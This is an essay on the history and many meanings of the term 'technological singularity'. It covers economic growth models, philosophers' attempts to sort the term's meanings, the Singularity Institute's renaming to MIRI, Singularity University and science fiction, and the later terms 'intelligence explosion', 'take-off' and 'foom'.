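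Growth is exponential before and after each jump in the growth rate, so nothing becomes infinite. Hanson's use of "singularity" is still close to the mathematical one, because a sudden change from one steady growth rate to a faster one makes a corner on a logarithmic scale, which is a finite singularity like the one in |x|. Real transitions are gradual, so the corner is rounded. The Industrial Revolution, for example, took a few centuries.

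Hanson's singularity doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. He argued that machines would only have to do most mental work about as well as people do. Human labour earns most of the income in rich countries, and raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years. But a factory could make machine workers as fast as customers wanted them, at a cost that fell as quickly as the cost of computing. His preferred route was to copy human brains into computers, which would produce minds no cleverer than the originals.

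The evidence for the pattern is thin, because it consists of only two jumps and the data for the first are poor. Hanson used a history of world output based on one by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), which relies on population estimates for the distant past. The foraging growth rate is therefore an average between two guesses about how many people there were. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposed checking the model against better data on foragers, whose growth should have been fairly smooth if the model is right. He also restated his forecast that within a century or so, the economy will switch, over five years or less, to doubling every month or faster.

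### Two types of growth explosion

Economists who write about AI have separate names for the two kinds of acceleration that "singularity" covers. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, take these names from a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Double-exponential growth is Type I, and hyperbolic growth is Type II. An economy that moves from 2% growth to a steady 30% undergoes neither kind of explosion.

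*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, introduces "singularities" as cases in which machine intelligence or economic growth becomes unbounded in finite time. Much of the chapter is about what might prevent them. One possible obstacle is an effect the economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy often shrinks. Farming is the usual example. People then spend most of their money in the industries that have not improved, and growth depends on how fast those industries improve.

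Suppose making a product takes an hour of computing and then an hour of human work. If computers become a million times faster, the product still takes an hour to make, so output can at most double. Further progress in computing adds almost nothing until machines can also do the human part.

Aghion and colleagues give an example of this effect in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but output grows at a steady exponential rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. The same effect can prevent an explosion when AI automates research, if some research steps still need people.

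Others define explosive growth by a threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, which includes an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 2.6 years. Usage was still divided in 2026. Roodman's "explosion" is literally infinite, as is the "intelligence explosion" of Cunningham and colleagues.

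### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus also chose a threshold, defining the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, which means a doubling in less than four years. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021.

The two inputs in his model are labour, which stands for everything that grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, as in Baumol's case, cheap computing ends up as a small part of total costs, and the slow input holds back growth. If it is above 1, firms keep replacing labour with information capital until almost the whole economy consists of information capital producing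 more of itself.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers, and information capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year, although workers received a vanishing share of total income.

Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but his formula never gives an infinite value at any date. In the long run the growth rate is

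h + c·e^(ht)

where h is the rate at which information capital improves and c is a constant. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, so output grows double-exponentially, like Kurzweil's computers. It is a Type I explosion. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, noted that Nordhaus does not distinguish the finite-time kind of singularity from the other.

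If the economy were heading for a Singularity of this type, several economic statistics should show it. Nordhaus checked six of them, mostly with American data that ended around 2014.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
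| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital as a rising share of all capital | A rise, though not for computer equipment in the latest period | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing that raise productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

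For the two positive results, he estimated how long the trend would take to reach the level at which growth becomes very fast. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

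This is a convincing description of the American economy in 2014, but the projected dates are unconvincing because Nordhaus extended the trends in straight lines, although the process speeds up in his own model. If capital were starting to replace labour in this way, its share would probably rise faster later, and the threshold would come sooner. The tests also measure only whether information capital replaces other inputs. They would not detect AI that speeds up research until its discoveries had raised productivity, which can take businesses years or decades, as Nordhaus says of earlier technologies.

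Kendiukhov preferred a literal definition of "singularity" because thresholds are arbitrary. He called a singularity "weak" when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and "strong" when it approaches infinity in finite time. People can disagree about where human level lies, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every possible threshold, so within the model they don't need to agree on one. Kendiukhov agrees that real machines cannot become infinitely intelligent, so someone would still have to choose a threshold to say whether a singularity has happened in the real world.

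American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter on growth explosions, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He expects "weak links", the tasks that remain hard to improve, to slow the acceleration. He points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.

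## Objections to the word and attempts to sort its meanings

Critics of the word "singularity" mainly object that it already means something else (mathematicians and physicists) or that it has too many meanings (philosophers and futurists). Some of them have looked for a better word, and others have tried to sort its meanings.

### Feedback and infinity

J. Storrs Hall wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that, as someone trained in mathematics, he had never really liked the term "singularity". To him it implies a hyperbola that goes to infinity in finite time, which is hard to find in a universe with physical laws like ours. He wrote that even if the whole Earth turned into solid uranium-235, a simple exponential would describe the explosion. Machines that design better machines form a positive feedback loop, and he thought such loops produce exponentials.

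That isn't true of all feedback loops. The equation dx/dt = x² also describes positive feedback, and its solution reaches infinity in finite time. Hall came across such a case himself when he turned to Hanson's history of jumps in the world economy's growth rate as a way to measure the Singularity. He noticed that an endless series of such jumps leads to a mathematical singularity. If every era lasts ten doublings and every jump makes growth 60 times as fast, an industrial era of 150 years would be followed by eras of two and a half years, 15 days, and six hours. The infinitely many eras after the industrial one would all be over in a little more than two and a half years.

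Hall "fixed" this by dividing the jump factor by about four each time, from 250 for farming to 60 for industry and 15 for the next jump. That jump would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one, over about a decade in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. The two known factors fit this series, but two jumps are weak evidence for any series. Hall also said the change was meant to get rid of the singularity.

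Some economists have done the same, according to Sandberg. In models where knowledge X grows as dX/dt = g·X^φ, an exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite at some future date, while an exponent below 1 implies there was no knowledge before some past date. A paper he quotes rules out both as implausible, which leaves only φ = 1, or exponential growth. Sandberg replied that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time.

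Felten argued that exponential growth is nothing special. Under Moore's law, computing capacity rose about ten-billionfold in fifty years, or 60% a year. He found that rate remarkable, but not the shape of the curve, which is the same as for a bank account earning compound interest. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and wrote that "virtually nothing" in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

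Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under the post that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Models such as Kremer's also provide the theoretical basis that Felten was missing. But Christiano didn't defend the literal sense of "singularity". He wrote that growth rates obviously can't rise for ever, and that the question is whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year. If they rose very much, he wrote, "most people would count that as a singularity".

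Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, conceded that the word would be quite appropriate if growth were going to reach infinity on some date, but wrote that practically no futurists believe this. He also disliked the word's suggestion that the event can happen only once, because he thought technology had already transformed human life irreversibly and would probably do so several more times. Hanson counts at least two past singularities, so he evidently doesn't think the word implies a single event.

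### Measuring intelligence

Walsh's point about scales is a problem even for people who expect only exponential growth. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line. But every 50 points multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33, so those odds grow exponentially, doubling every two years and five months. Both measures are correct, and more games would not show which of them is "really" intelligence.

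Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He therefore has to assume that intelligence can be measured on "an appropriate and reasonable scale", but he doesn't specify one. This may not matter much for his purposes, since he mainly wanted to argue that a runaway is improbable. He did expect superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but thought we might have to program much of their intelligence "painfully ourselves".

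### The search for a better word

Brad Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, argued that the term is wrong for readers who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, thought that Vinge's idea was important and needed a name. But the change Vinge described would be continuous. Human ancestors without language could not have understood poetry, yet nobody can point to the second when a language fit for Shakespeare arose. Templeton preferred the image of a blind corner, a sharp but not impossibly sharp turn that people can't see around until they get there. (He also wrote that 1/x "increases exponentially" near zero, so knowing what a singularity is doesn't protect anyone from confusing the two kinds of growth.)

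Brian Atkins replied under the post that if AI improved itself fast enough, the word would come very close to its original mathematical meaning. He suggested that people might look back and say everything changed during 75.8 hours in 2018. His argument is about speed, so growth over those three days could follow any curve. But on a chart covering centuries, the change would look like a jump, which is a singularity in the wider mathematical sense.

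Other readers suggested "the Spike", "tipping point" and "the Emergence". Brian Hurt proposed "technological phase change", because ice follows predictable rules until it melts and then follows new ones that nobody could have worked out from the ice. The comparison is good, but a melting point is itself a singularity in the mathematical sense. The graph of free energy, a quantity physicists use to study melting, against temperature has a corner at the melting point, like the one in |x|, though nothing becomes infinite there.

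Templeton later chose "the Takeoff". In *Better word than "singularity"*, he wrote that Kurzweil had used "singularity" in his book title against Templeton's advice. "Take-off" caught on, but people use it alongside "singularity" rather than in its place.

Neither Templeton nor Tyler gave evidence about how the public understands the word. Sandberg described a more specific harm, writing that the name leads people to assume the theory involves a mathematical singularity and so to dismiss it as unphysical. If he is right, the word has hurt the people who use it, because critics can reject a claim about infinity that hardly anyone makes.

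### What physicists mean by it

Sabine Hossenfelder complained on her physics blog Backreaction (2014) that reading about the technological singularity was painful. One author told her the word comes from physics and means the "unknowable centre of a black hole". Another wrote that nobody can see past the singularity, just as nobody can see past an event horizon. She then checked a dictionary, which defined the word as "the mathematical representation of a black hole".

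Hut's objection goes further. He thinks futurists have misunderstood what a singularity means. Whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, he wrote, new laws will take over, so the singularity is only a hint that new knowledge is near. The physicist Juan Maldacena, whom Godparticle (2026) quotes in *Singularity is just the name for things we don't understand*, takes the same view of the infinite curvature inside black holes. Hut calls the technological singularity a "glaring example" of taking the shorthand literally. Technologies have grown exponentially, sometimes for a surprisingly long time, but in his view futurists extend the curves beyond their valid range.

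Vinge could have agreed with nearly all of this. He had borrowed the word to name a place where a simple model fails, and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he described the mathematical meaning as "a place where some regularity property is lost". Solomonoff had said much the same about the infinity in his equations. At 17, Yudkowsky did expect a literal infinity, but few others have made the mistake that Hut describes. Hut's example, extending Moore's law too far, doesn't fit his diagnosis. It is an ordinary forecasting error, because an exponential never leads to division by zero.

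Hut and Vinge differ about what happens after the model fails. In Hut's example of the atom, quantum mechanics replaced an impossible collapse with stable atoms whose behavior physicists can now calculate very accurately, which made the world look calmer and easier to predict. Vinge instead expected a real upheaval, with new models that no human could understand.

A failing equation can't show which of them is right. The researchers Johansen and Sornette, in a passage Sandberg quotes, write only that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Growth in the new regime may be faster or slower. In one case where we know the result, world population, growth fell below the hyperbola decades before the date when the formula reached infinity, which is closer to what Hut would expect.

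Vinge's usage also has a precedent in physics. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* notes that James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in the 19th century, wrote of "singular points" where prediction becomes impossible. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". If the rock sits on a ridge between two valleys, an imperceptible push decides which way it will go. The rock is motionless on the ridge, so a singular point in this sense doesn't require any quantity to be large, let alone infinite. But Maxwell's observer understands what will happen in either valley and lacks only a precise enough measurement, whereas Vinge thought that people would lack the concepts to understand the outcome.

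During the 1998 discussion of his idea, Vinge considered replacing "singularity" with "horizon". In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would more properly see the event as a horizon. He kept "singularity" partly because "horizon" sounded too much like earlier technological changes, which flexible human minds could absorb, whereas he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

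### Three claims and three schools

Hanson had invited 34 people to that discussion, hoping for a proper critical debate. During it, he complained that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

In a contribution that Tyler quotes, Nick Bostrom separated three possible meanings of the word. He called them verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and unpredictability, a point beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows from physics. None of these requires an infinite quantity, since even verticality, despite its name, requires only very fast development.

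Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of the definition. If AI became superhuman and technology advanced rapidly, but people could still predict a good deal, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling to avoid misunderstandings. He wanted to keep unpredictability out of the definition, because people who could know nothing about the world after the singularity would have no reason to try to make it go well.

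On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers in the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

- Accelerating change, the school of Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which people can date future inventions fairly precisely.
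- The event horizon school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter still. The strong claim compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence then shoots upward until it meets physical limits.

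Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that people can foresee what superhuman minds will achieve, which the event horizon school denies. Such a forecaster also assumes that those minds will improve computers no faster than human engineers did, which the explosion school denies. These two schools also conflict, since nobody can predict that intelligence will quickly reach its physical limits if the future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out this last conflict.

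A follower of Kurzweil might answer that the curve already allows for smarter designers, because every generation of computers has helped to design the next. But this assumes that the new designers will speed up progress by just enough to keep the curve going, which past data can't show.

Yudkowsky was annoyed when people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, in which the singularity is an unspecified "huge nerd thing" that some crazy nerds think is going to happen. He blamed this meaning on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. Infinity doesn't appear in his three schools, although he had predicted infinite computing power eleven years earlier. David Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's essay from that time is now labeled "obsolete". LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, still uses the three schools on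 its page about the singularity, where it says it focuses on the intelligence explosion.

### Nine meanings

Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature. Much like Bostrom, he considered the largest groups to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation, such as people merging into a kind of super-organism, and a crisis when a society becomes too complex to be stable.

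In one of the nine meanings, the singularity is the point halfway up an S-curve where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow down. This is almost the reverse of the popular meaning. Yudkowsky had dismissed this definition because nothing interesting seemed to follow from it.

Sandberg also showed that a singularity in some of these senses needs no acceleration. In his example, people all score between 100 and 103 on an intelligence scale, while machines start at zero and gain one point a year. For a century, hardly anyone pays attention, and then within three years the machines overtake everybody. Sandberg calls this a "linear singularity". Growth is steady, but observers see a sudden event because people's scores are so close together.

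Only one of the nine meanings, infinite progress in a finite time, is literal. Sandberg remarks that few, if any, people find it plausible, though the physicist Frank Tipler may be an exception. Tipler theorizes that if the universe eventually collapses, the minds in it could process an infinite amount of information before the end. They would have only a finite time left by an outside clock, but they would experience it as endless.

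*Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) adds that the singularity may be local or global, and that it may occur on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combined with the nine meanings, these distinctions give 72 possibilities, though not all of them make sense. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists nearly twice as many meanings.

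### Chalmers's core sense

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which machines design ever faster machines in ever less time. Either could happen without the other. If each generation of machines took the same time to design, for example, intelligence might grow only exponentially.

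Chalmers then combined the two. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this repeats without limit. Infinitely many generations fit into four years, as in Yudkowsky's series, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. Two minutes before the four years are up, the machines would be a million times as fast as at the start but less than seven times as intelligent. Chalmers wrote that this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'". He expected physical laws to prevent it, but he thought that the limits were probably far above human ability, and that a process which came near them would be similar enough for the name to be "not altogether inappropriate".

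He then defined three senses of the word. The loose sense covers ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. What he called the core sense falls between these two and means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or growth to infinity. The table compares the four schemes.

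| Meaning | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky | Sandberg | Chalmers | Must anything become infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast or accelerating change | Verticality | Accelerating change | Accelerating change | Loose sense, in part | No |
| Technology that speeds up its own development | – | – | Self-improving technology | – | No |
| Minds that design smarter minds | – | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion | Core sense | No |
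| Superhuman intelligence | Superintelligence | – | Emergence of superintelligence | – | No |
| Failure of prediction | Unpredictability | Event horizon | Prediction horizon | Loose sense, in part | No |
| New form of organisation | – | – | Phase transition | – | No |
| Crisis caused by complexity | – | – | Complexity disaster | – | No, though some models of it reach infinity |
| Growth at its fastest, about to slow | – | – | Inflexion point | – | No |
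| Infinite progress in finite time | – | – | Infinite progress | Very strict sense | Yes |

Whether a given future contains a singularity can depend on these distinctions. If people slowly programmed a superhuman machine themselves, as Walsh thought they might, it would count as superintelligence on Bostrom's list but not as a singularity in Chalmers's core sense, because no machine would have designed a smarter one.

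The core sense doesn't require much speed either. Chalmers allowed decades for machines to go from slightly smarter than any human to superintelligent, which he defined as at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he called the increase "rapid" but again didn't mention infinity.

### Keeping only the strict sense

Kendiukhov preferred the literal definition, infinite machine intelligence in a finite time, as the least ambiguous. He pointed out that if a singularity only means that machines overtake people, the growth leading up to it can be linear or even slower. He also argued that once a singularity in the literal sense has occurred, "any other singularity is achieved as well".

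This is true of definitions that set a threshold for the same quantity, but not of those based on failed prediction, since a hyperbola is predictable up to its last moment, or on the inflexion point, where growth has to slow down.

The date of a singularity in the strict sense also depends on how AI compares with people. In Kendiukhov's basic model, human engineers double the power of AI every 18 months until it equals their intelligence. AI then takes over the engineering, and its growth becomes hyperbolic. If people are 100 times as intelligent as AI at the start, it catches up after ten years and reaches infinity 2.2 years later. If they are 1,000 times as intelligent, both events happen five years later. People who disagree about when AI will reach human level will therefore disagree by the same number of years about when it will reach infinity.

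The choice of scale also matters, as Ord's example of the perfectly reliable machine shows, so the strict definition is unambiguous only once people agree on what to measure.

### Bostrom gives up the word

By 2014, Bostrom no longer thought the word "singularity" was worth clarifying. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations" (Bostrom, 2014). Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word for more precise terms. He was interested in an intelligence explosion, and particularly in machine superintelligence.

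Bostrom objected to the word because it caused confusion and because of its associations, not because nothing would become infinite. His book opens with the history of world economic growth, including Hanson's jumps, but he immediately warns that he places little weight on it and says there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

"Intelligence explosion" has since become ambiguous too, but it at least names the process that Bostrom meant. He did use "singularity" again later in the book, in the mathematical sense, for the definite date on which the growth curve goes to infinity in a simple model of self-improving AI. He added that the model's assumptions would fail before the AI got that far.

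## How organisations and fiction spread the word, and who dropped it

By 2014, a research institute, an annual conference and a university had put "singularity" in their names, though they didn't mean the same thing by it. Novelists had made it both a stock subject and a joke. Bostrom dropped the word that year because of its many meanings and utopian associations.

### From a mailing list to an institute

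Many early users of the word belonged to the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology and live indefinitely. Yudkowsky's calculation of infinite computing power appeared on their mailing list in 1996. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, had begun compiling a lexicon of the group's vocabulary a few years earlier. In the version he posted to the list, More (2001) defined the singularity as a point or short period when development accelerates so much "that nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived", and credited the term to Vinge, 1986. His definition combines fast change with unpredictability and does not specify a growth curve.

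In 1991 an Extropian who went by the name Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for people who believed in the singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he didn't do much with the word, so Yudkowsky asked for ownership of it and got it.

In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He would approve each member himself, relaxing his standards for any interested millionaire. The rules excluded debate about whether a future was desirable and about "the Singularity proper", so members could work towards the Singularity without agreeing on what it was.

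Yudkowsky (2000) defended this looseness the following year in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He wrote that someone who expected only an economic boom that ended poverty should divide their efforts in much the same way as someone who expected machines to turn the whole planet into tiny computers. He accepted "Singularity" as a word for either superhuman intelligence or drastic change from accelerating progress. But he insisted that it was a natural event, "something really cool that happens when we press a button", and warned that "the meme will disintegrate" if people let the word cover mystical events too.

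A broad definition suited a movement that was short of members and money. If Yudkowsky had required everyone to believe in infinite growth, he would have excluded Vinge.

At least one Singularitarian used the literal definition. Gordon Worley, who edited *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, described the Singularity as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast". His example was an AI that designs faster and faster processors for itself, each in half the time of the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. But two paragraphs later he wrote that the Singularity is "not quite so simple", and called it a turning point in the history of the universe and a kind of horizon, "but one that can be approached".

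Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its aim was to create a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. When it obtained tax-exempt status the next year, the Institute announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity, in a statement carried in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The word in the Institute's name therefore meant something programmers could build, rather than a growth curve or a limit on prediction.

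The blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004) preserves a longer description from the Institute. The Institute defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and explained the name by saying that our model of the future fails much as physics fails at the centre of a black hole. It added that the effect "snowballs", because the first smarter minds can create still smarter ones. This description mixes two of the schools that Yudkowsky separated in 2007, when he complained about "Singularity paste".

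### A conference and a university

The Institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and held it every year until 2012. In a notice for a talk at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, the Institute said the Summit drew about 1,000 people and coverage from *Time*, *Forbes* and *The New York Times*. Audiences heard about both Kurzweil's exponential trends and the Institute's idea of self-improving machines under the name "singularity".

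Singularity University took its name from Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, had the idea for the university while reading the book, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He and Kurzweil founded it in 2008. The first course, at a NASA site in California the following summer, lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000.

Singularity University, the organisation that used the word most prominently, taught about exponential growth, which has no singularity. In the launch announcement, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus*, Kurzweil said the world was in "the steep part of the exponential trajectory" of information technology, which is the knee of the curve again. In the Huffington Post's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis said its purpose was to help leaders understand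 and guide "exponentially advancing technologies". Ten years later, Singularity University (2019) had shortened the phrase to "exponential technologies".

Vinge's meaning was also lost. He chose the word for a point beyond which he thought nobody could see, but Singularity University says on its website that its name reflects a mission to help leaders "see beyond the horizon".

The same page includes Diamandis's summary of Kurzweil's forecast that this century will bring 20,000 years of technological change. Diamandis takes this to mean going "from the birth of agriculture to the birth of the internet twice". He seems to have counted ordinary years, since farming began a little over 10,000 years ago, but Kurzweil meant years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. By Kurzweil's estimates, progress at that rate would cover everything from the first farms to the internet twice in about 40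 years, so he was forecasting roughly 500 times as much change as Diamandis describes.

### The rapture of the nerds

Novelists who took Vinge seriously had to write about a world that he said they could not imagine. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes several ways around this. Some novels, such as David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), show the strain as the event approaches and end before it happens. In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), it happened long before the story begins. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) continues through it, up to the dismantling of the solar system to make computers, but follows characters who remain recognisably human. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), the cause is biology, not computers. These plots need a time before the change and a time after it, but they work equally well with any growth curve in between.

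The word picked up simpler meanings as it spread. A character in a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge" and explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that nobody can keep up. In 1994 a writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described talk of the Singularity as the symptom of an illness whose sufferers became excited and dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete.

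The joke that lasted was to call the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief of many evangelical Christians that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. A character uses the phrase in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and the statistician Cosma Shalizi used it in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod may not have invented it. In an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross said that MacLeod had got it from somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where. Stross and Doctorow had just published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

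Some Extropians read MacLeod with interest. In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book" and that he had enjoyed finding out what their worst crimes were.

The religious overtones that satirists picked up were already present in advocates' own writing. In *Principles*, Yudkowsky asked anyone who identified the Singularity with Armageddon to keep quiet about it, but he also included a section headed "Apotheosis" (becoming a god), which held out the possibility of "life without bound, without end" for every human being. He added that this future might be unattainable, and that superintelligences might instead break people up for their atoms. Worley's FAQ promised general enlightenment and an end to suffering.

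A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. Whether machines can design better machines depends on the returns to research, not on anyone's hopes. Stross made a more useful version of the objection in his talk *dude you broke the future* (2018). He called transhumanism, the movement for enhancing humans through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and pointed to the places in the story of the AI singularity where the next step is in effect "and then a miracle happens". A missing step is a real flaw in an argument, and Yudkowsky's 1996 series had one, because he never explained how the factories would keep up.

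Even sceptical authors may have helped spread the idea. The article *There and Back Again* cites Stross's *Accelerando* and a novel by Doctorow as examples of science fiction that encourages belief in the Singularity by making it seem normal. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" in 2012, and Doctorow found parts of the Singularity story as exciting as its promoters did.

For some people the joke replaced the original meaning. The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) complains that the word went "off the semantic rails" after 2000 and came to mean people uploading their minds into pleasant simulations. The blogger wanted a name for technology that speeds up its own development until even the near future is unpredictable, and had been using "whitewater world" without much conviction. The complaint seems fair, but the word had no single clear meaning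 before 2000 either, as Hanson's 1998 discussion showed.

### The Institute sells its name

In December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It planned to expand the conference to match its own courses, so AI and robotics would share the programme with energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. It also bought the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000.

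The Singularity Institute was also changing direction. Muehlhauser wrote in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement, and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds went into a fund for a team to work on the mathematics of friendly AI.

The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons. The sale required a new name so that people would not confuse the Institute with the university. During its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's work can change. The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and suited the turn to technical research.

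None of these reasons concerns infinity or the confusion of meanings that bothered Bostrom. A commenter from outside the Institute came closest to his complaint. On the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, the commenter welcomed the change because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "weird initial associations". The Institute's staff may have agreed, but they wrote in their announcement that they had positive associations with the old name. They gave it up as part of a sale to an organisation that still found it valuable.

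### Intelligence explosion, take-off and foom

The Institute already had other terms. The same December newsletter mentions a paper called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and new wiki entries on "AI takeoff" and "recursive self-improvement". The introductory website AISafety.info now describes "singularity" as inconsistently used and "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". Some researchers still use "software-only singularity" for runaway progress in software, and company leaders have since revived "singularity" for the general public.

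"Intelligence explosion" has the clearest origin, in Good's 1965 paper. The origin of "take-off" in this sense is less clear. Vinge distinguished hard from soft take-offs in his 2003 notes. Worley's undated FAQ also uses "hard take off", without defining it, as if Singularitarians already knew the term. He must have written it before 2005, because he gives that year as the earliest predicted date for a hard take-off. It is unclear which of them wrote first, and both may have picked up the term from somebody else.

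"Foom" is roughly a synonym for a hard take-off. AISafety.info suggests that it may imitate the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume. People associate it mostly with a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, though it isn't certain that either of them coined it. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky argued that it would come suddenly, from one AI improving itself, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and spread across many projects.

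These terms avoid the suggestion of infinity, but they don't match the growth curves any better. AISafety.info cites Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" that results in hyperbolic growth. By "slow" he means continuous, with no sudden jump at the start, and he still thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. His "slow" forecast therefore contains a literal mathematical singularity, while a sudden jump between two finite levels of ability, which many people would call a foom, does not.

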